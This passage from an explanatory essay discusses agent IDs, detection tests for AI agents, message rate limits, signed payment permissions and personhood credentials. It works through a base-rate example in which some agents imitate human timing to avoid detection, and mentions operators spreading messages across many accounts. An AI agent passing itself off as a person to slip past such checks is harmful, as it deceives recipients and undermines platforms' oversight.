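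Some proposals for agent IDs depend directly on detection. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that websites could use tests similar to CAPTCHAs and demand an ID from visitors who fail. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests watching for visitors who act faster than people usually do, and giving them less access or monitoring them more closely. A person wrongly flagged by such a test would need another way to continue.

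### The agents that remain

If honest agents identify themselves, the agents left to detect are fewer but harder to find. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 senders are agents. Suppose 160 of them are honest and make no effort to hide, while 40 imitate human timing. Suppose also that a test catches 90% of the honest agents and 20% of the imitators, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 people.

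| | No agent identifies itself | The 160 honest agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified agents | 200 | 40 |
| Agents flagged | 152 | 8 |
| People wrongly flagged | 490 | 490 |
| Share of flagged senders who are agents | 24% | 1.6% |
| Unidentified agents missed | 48 | 32 |

Recipients are better off when the honest agents identify themselves, because fewer agents go unnoticed. But a flagged correspondent is then much less likely to be an agent. To bring that likelihood back to 24%, the test would have to wrongly flag only about 26 people instead of 490 while still catching all eight agents.

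Detectors may also have less suitable data to learn from. Signed requests give researchers many examples of known agents, but agents that identify themselves have no reason to imitate people. A detector trained on these examples could score very well in tests and still miss most of the agents that do imitate people.

Identification makes some detection easier. A site can exempt signed agents from its timing tests, so a regular schedule or a fast reply no longer counts against them. When a visitor claims a known name, the site can simply check whether the signature is valid.

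### Letters, payments and public influence

Someone who gets a single letter from a stranger rarely needs to know whether a person or an agent wrote it. If they answer an interesting question about their work and the sender turns out to be an agent, they lose a few minutes. A voluntary label and an ordinary spam filter are enough for most such mail. But if a week of friendly messages leads to a request for money, the recipient would do better to verify the sender's identity through another channel than to study the reply times.

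Email providers and forums have more at stake, because they carry the messages of every sender. Chan and colleagues recommend IDs especially for agents that make payments or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a limited rate. A platform could apply that limit to everyone without an ID.

Suppose a platform limits each account to 80 messages a day, roughly what one person could type by hand. An unrestricted agent could send 4,320 a day. To send that many under the limit, an operator would need 54 accounts, and the platform could then look for connections among them.

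For payments and account changes, identification and limits on actions can replace much of the effort to tell agents from people. A merchant needs to know that the customer authorised the purchase, and a signed permission is better evidence of that than human-looking mouse movement. Fraud detection is still necessary because thieves can steal keys and passwords. With Web Bot Auth, a company can't cancel a stolen key immediately. It can remove the key from its website, but other sites may accept the key until they refresh their saved copies.

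Public influence is the hardest case. Each post in a campaign may be lawful and harmless by itself, but the campaign deceives by making a few operators look like thousands of people. A spending cap is irrelevant, and an operator who wants to deceive will not register. A personhood credential addresses the problem most directly because it limits the number of accounts per person, but a platform that required one would exclude people who cannot get a credential or do not trust its issuer. The platform would also have to watch for people who rent out their credentials, perhaps by comparing the timing of activity across many accounts.
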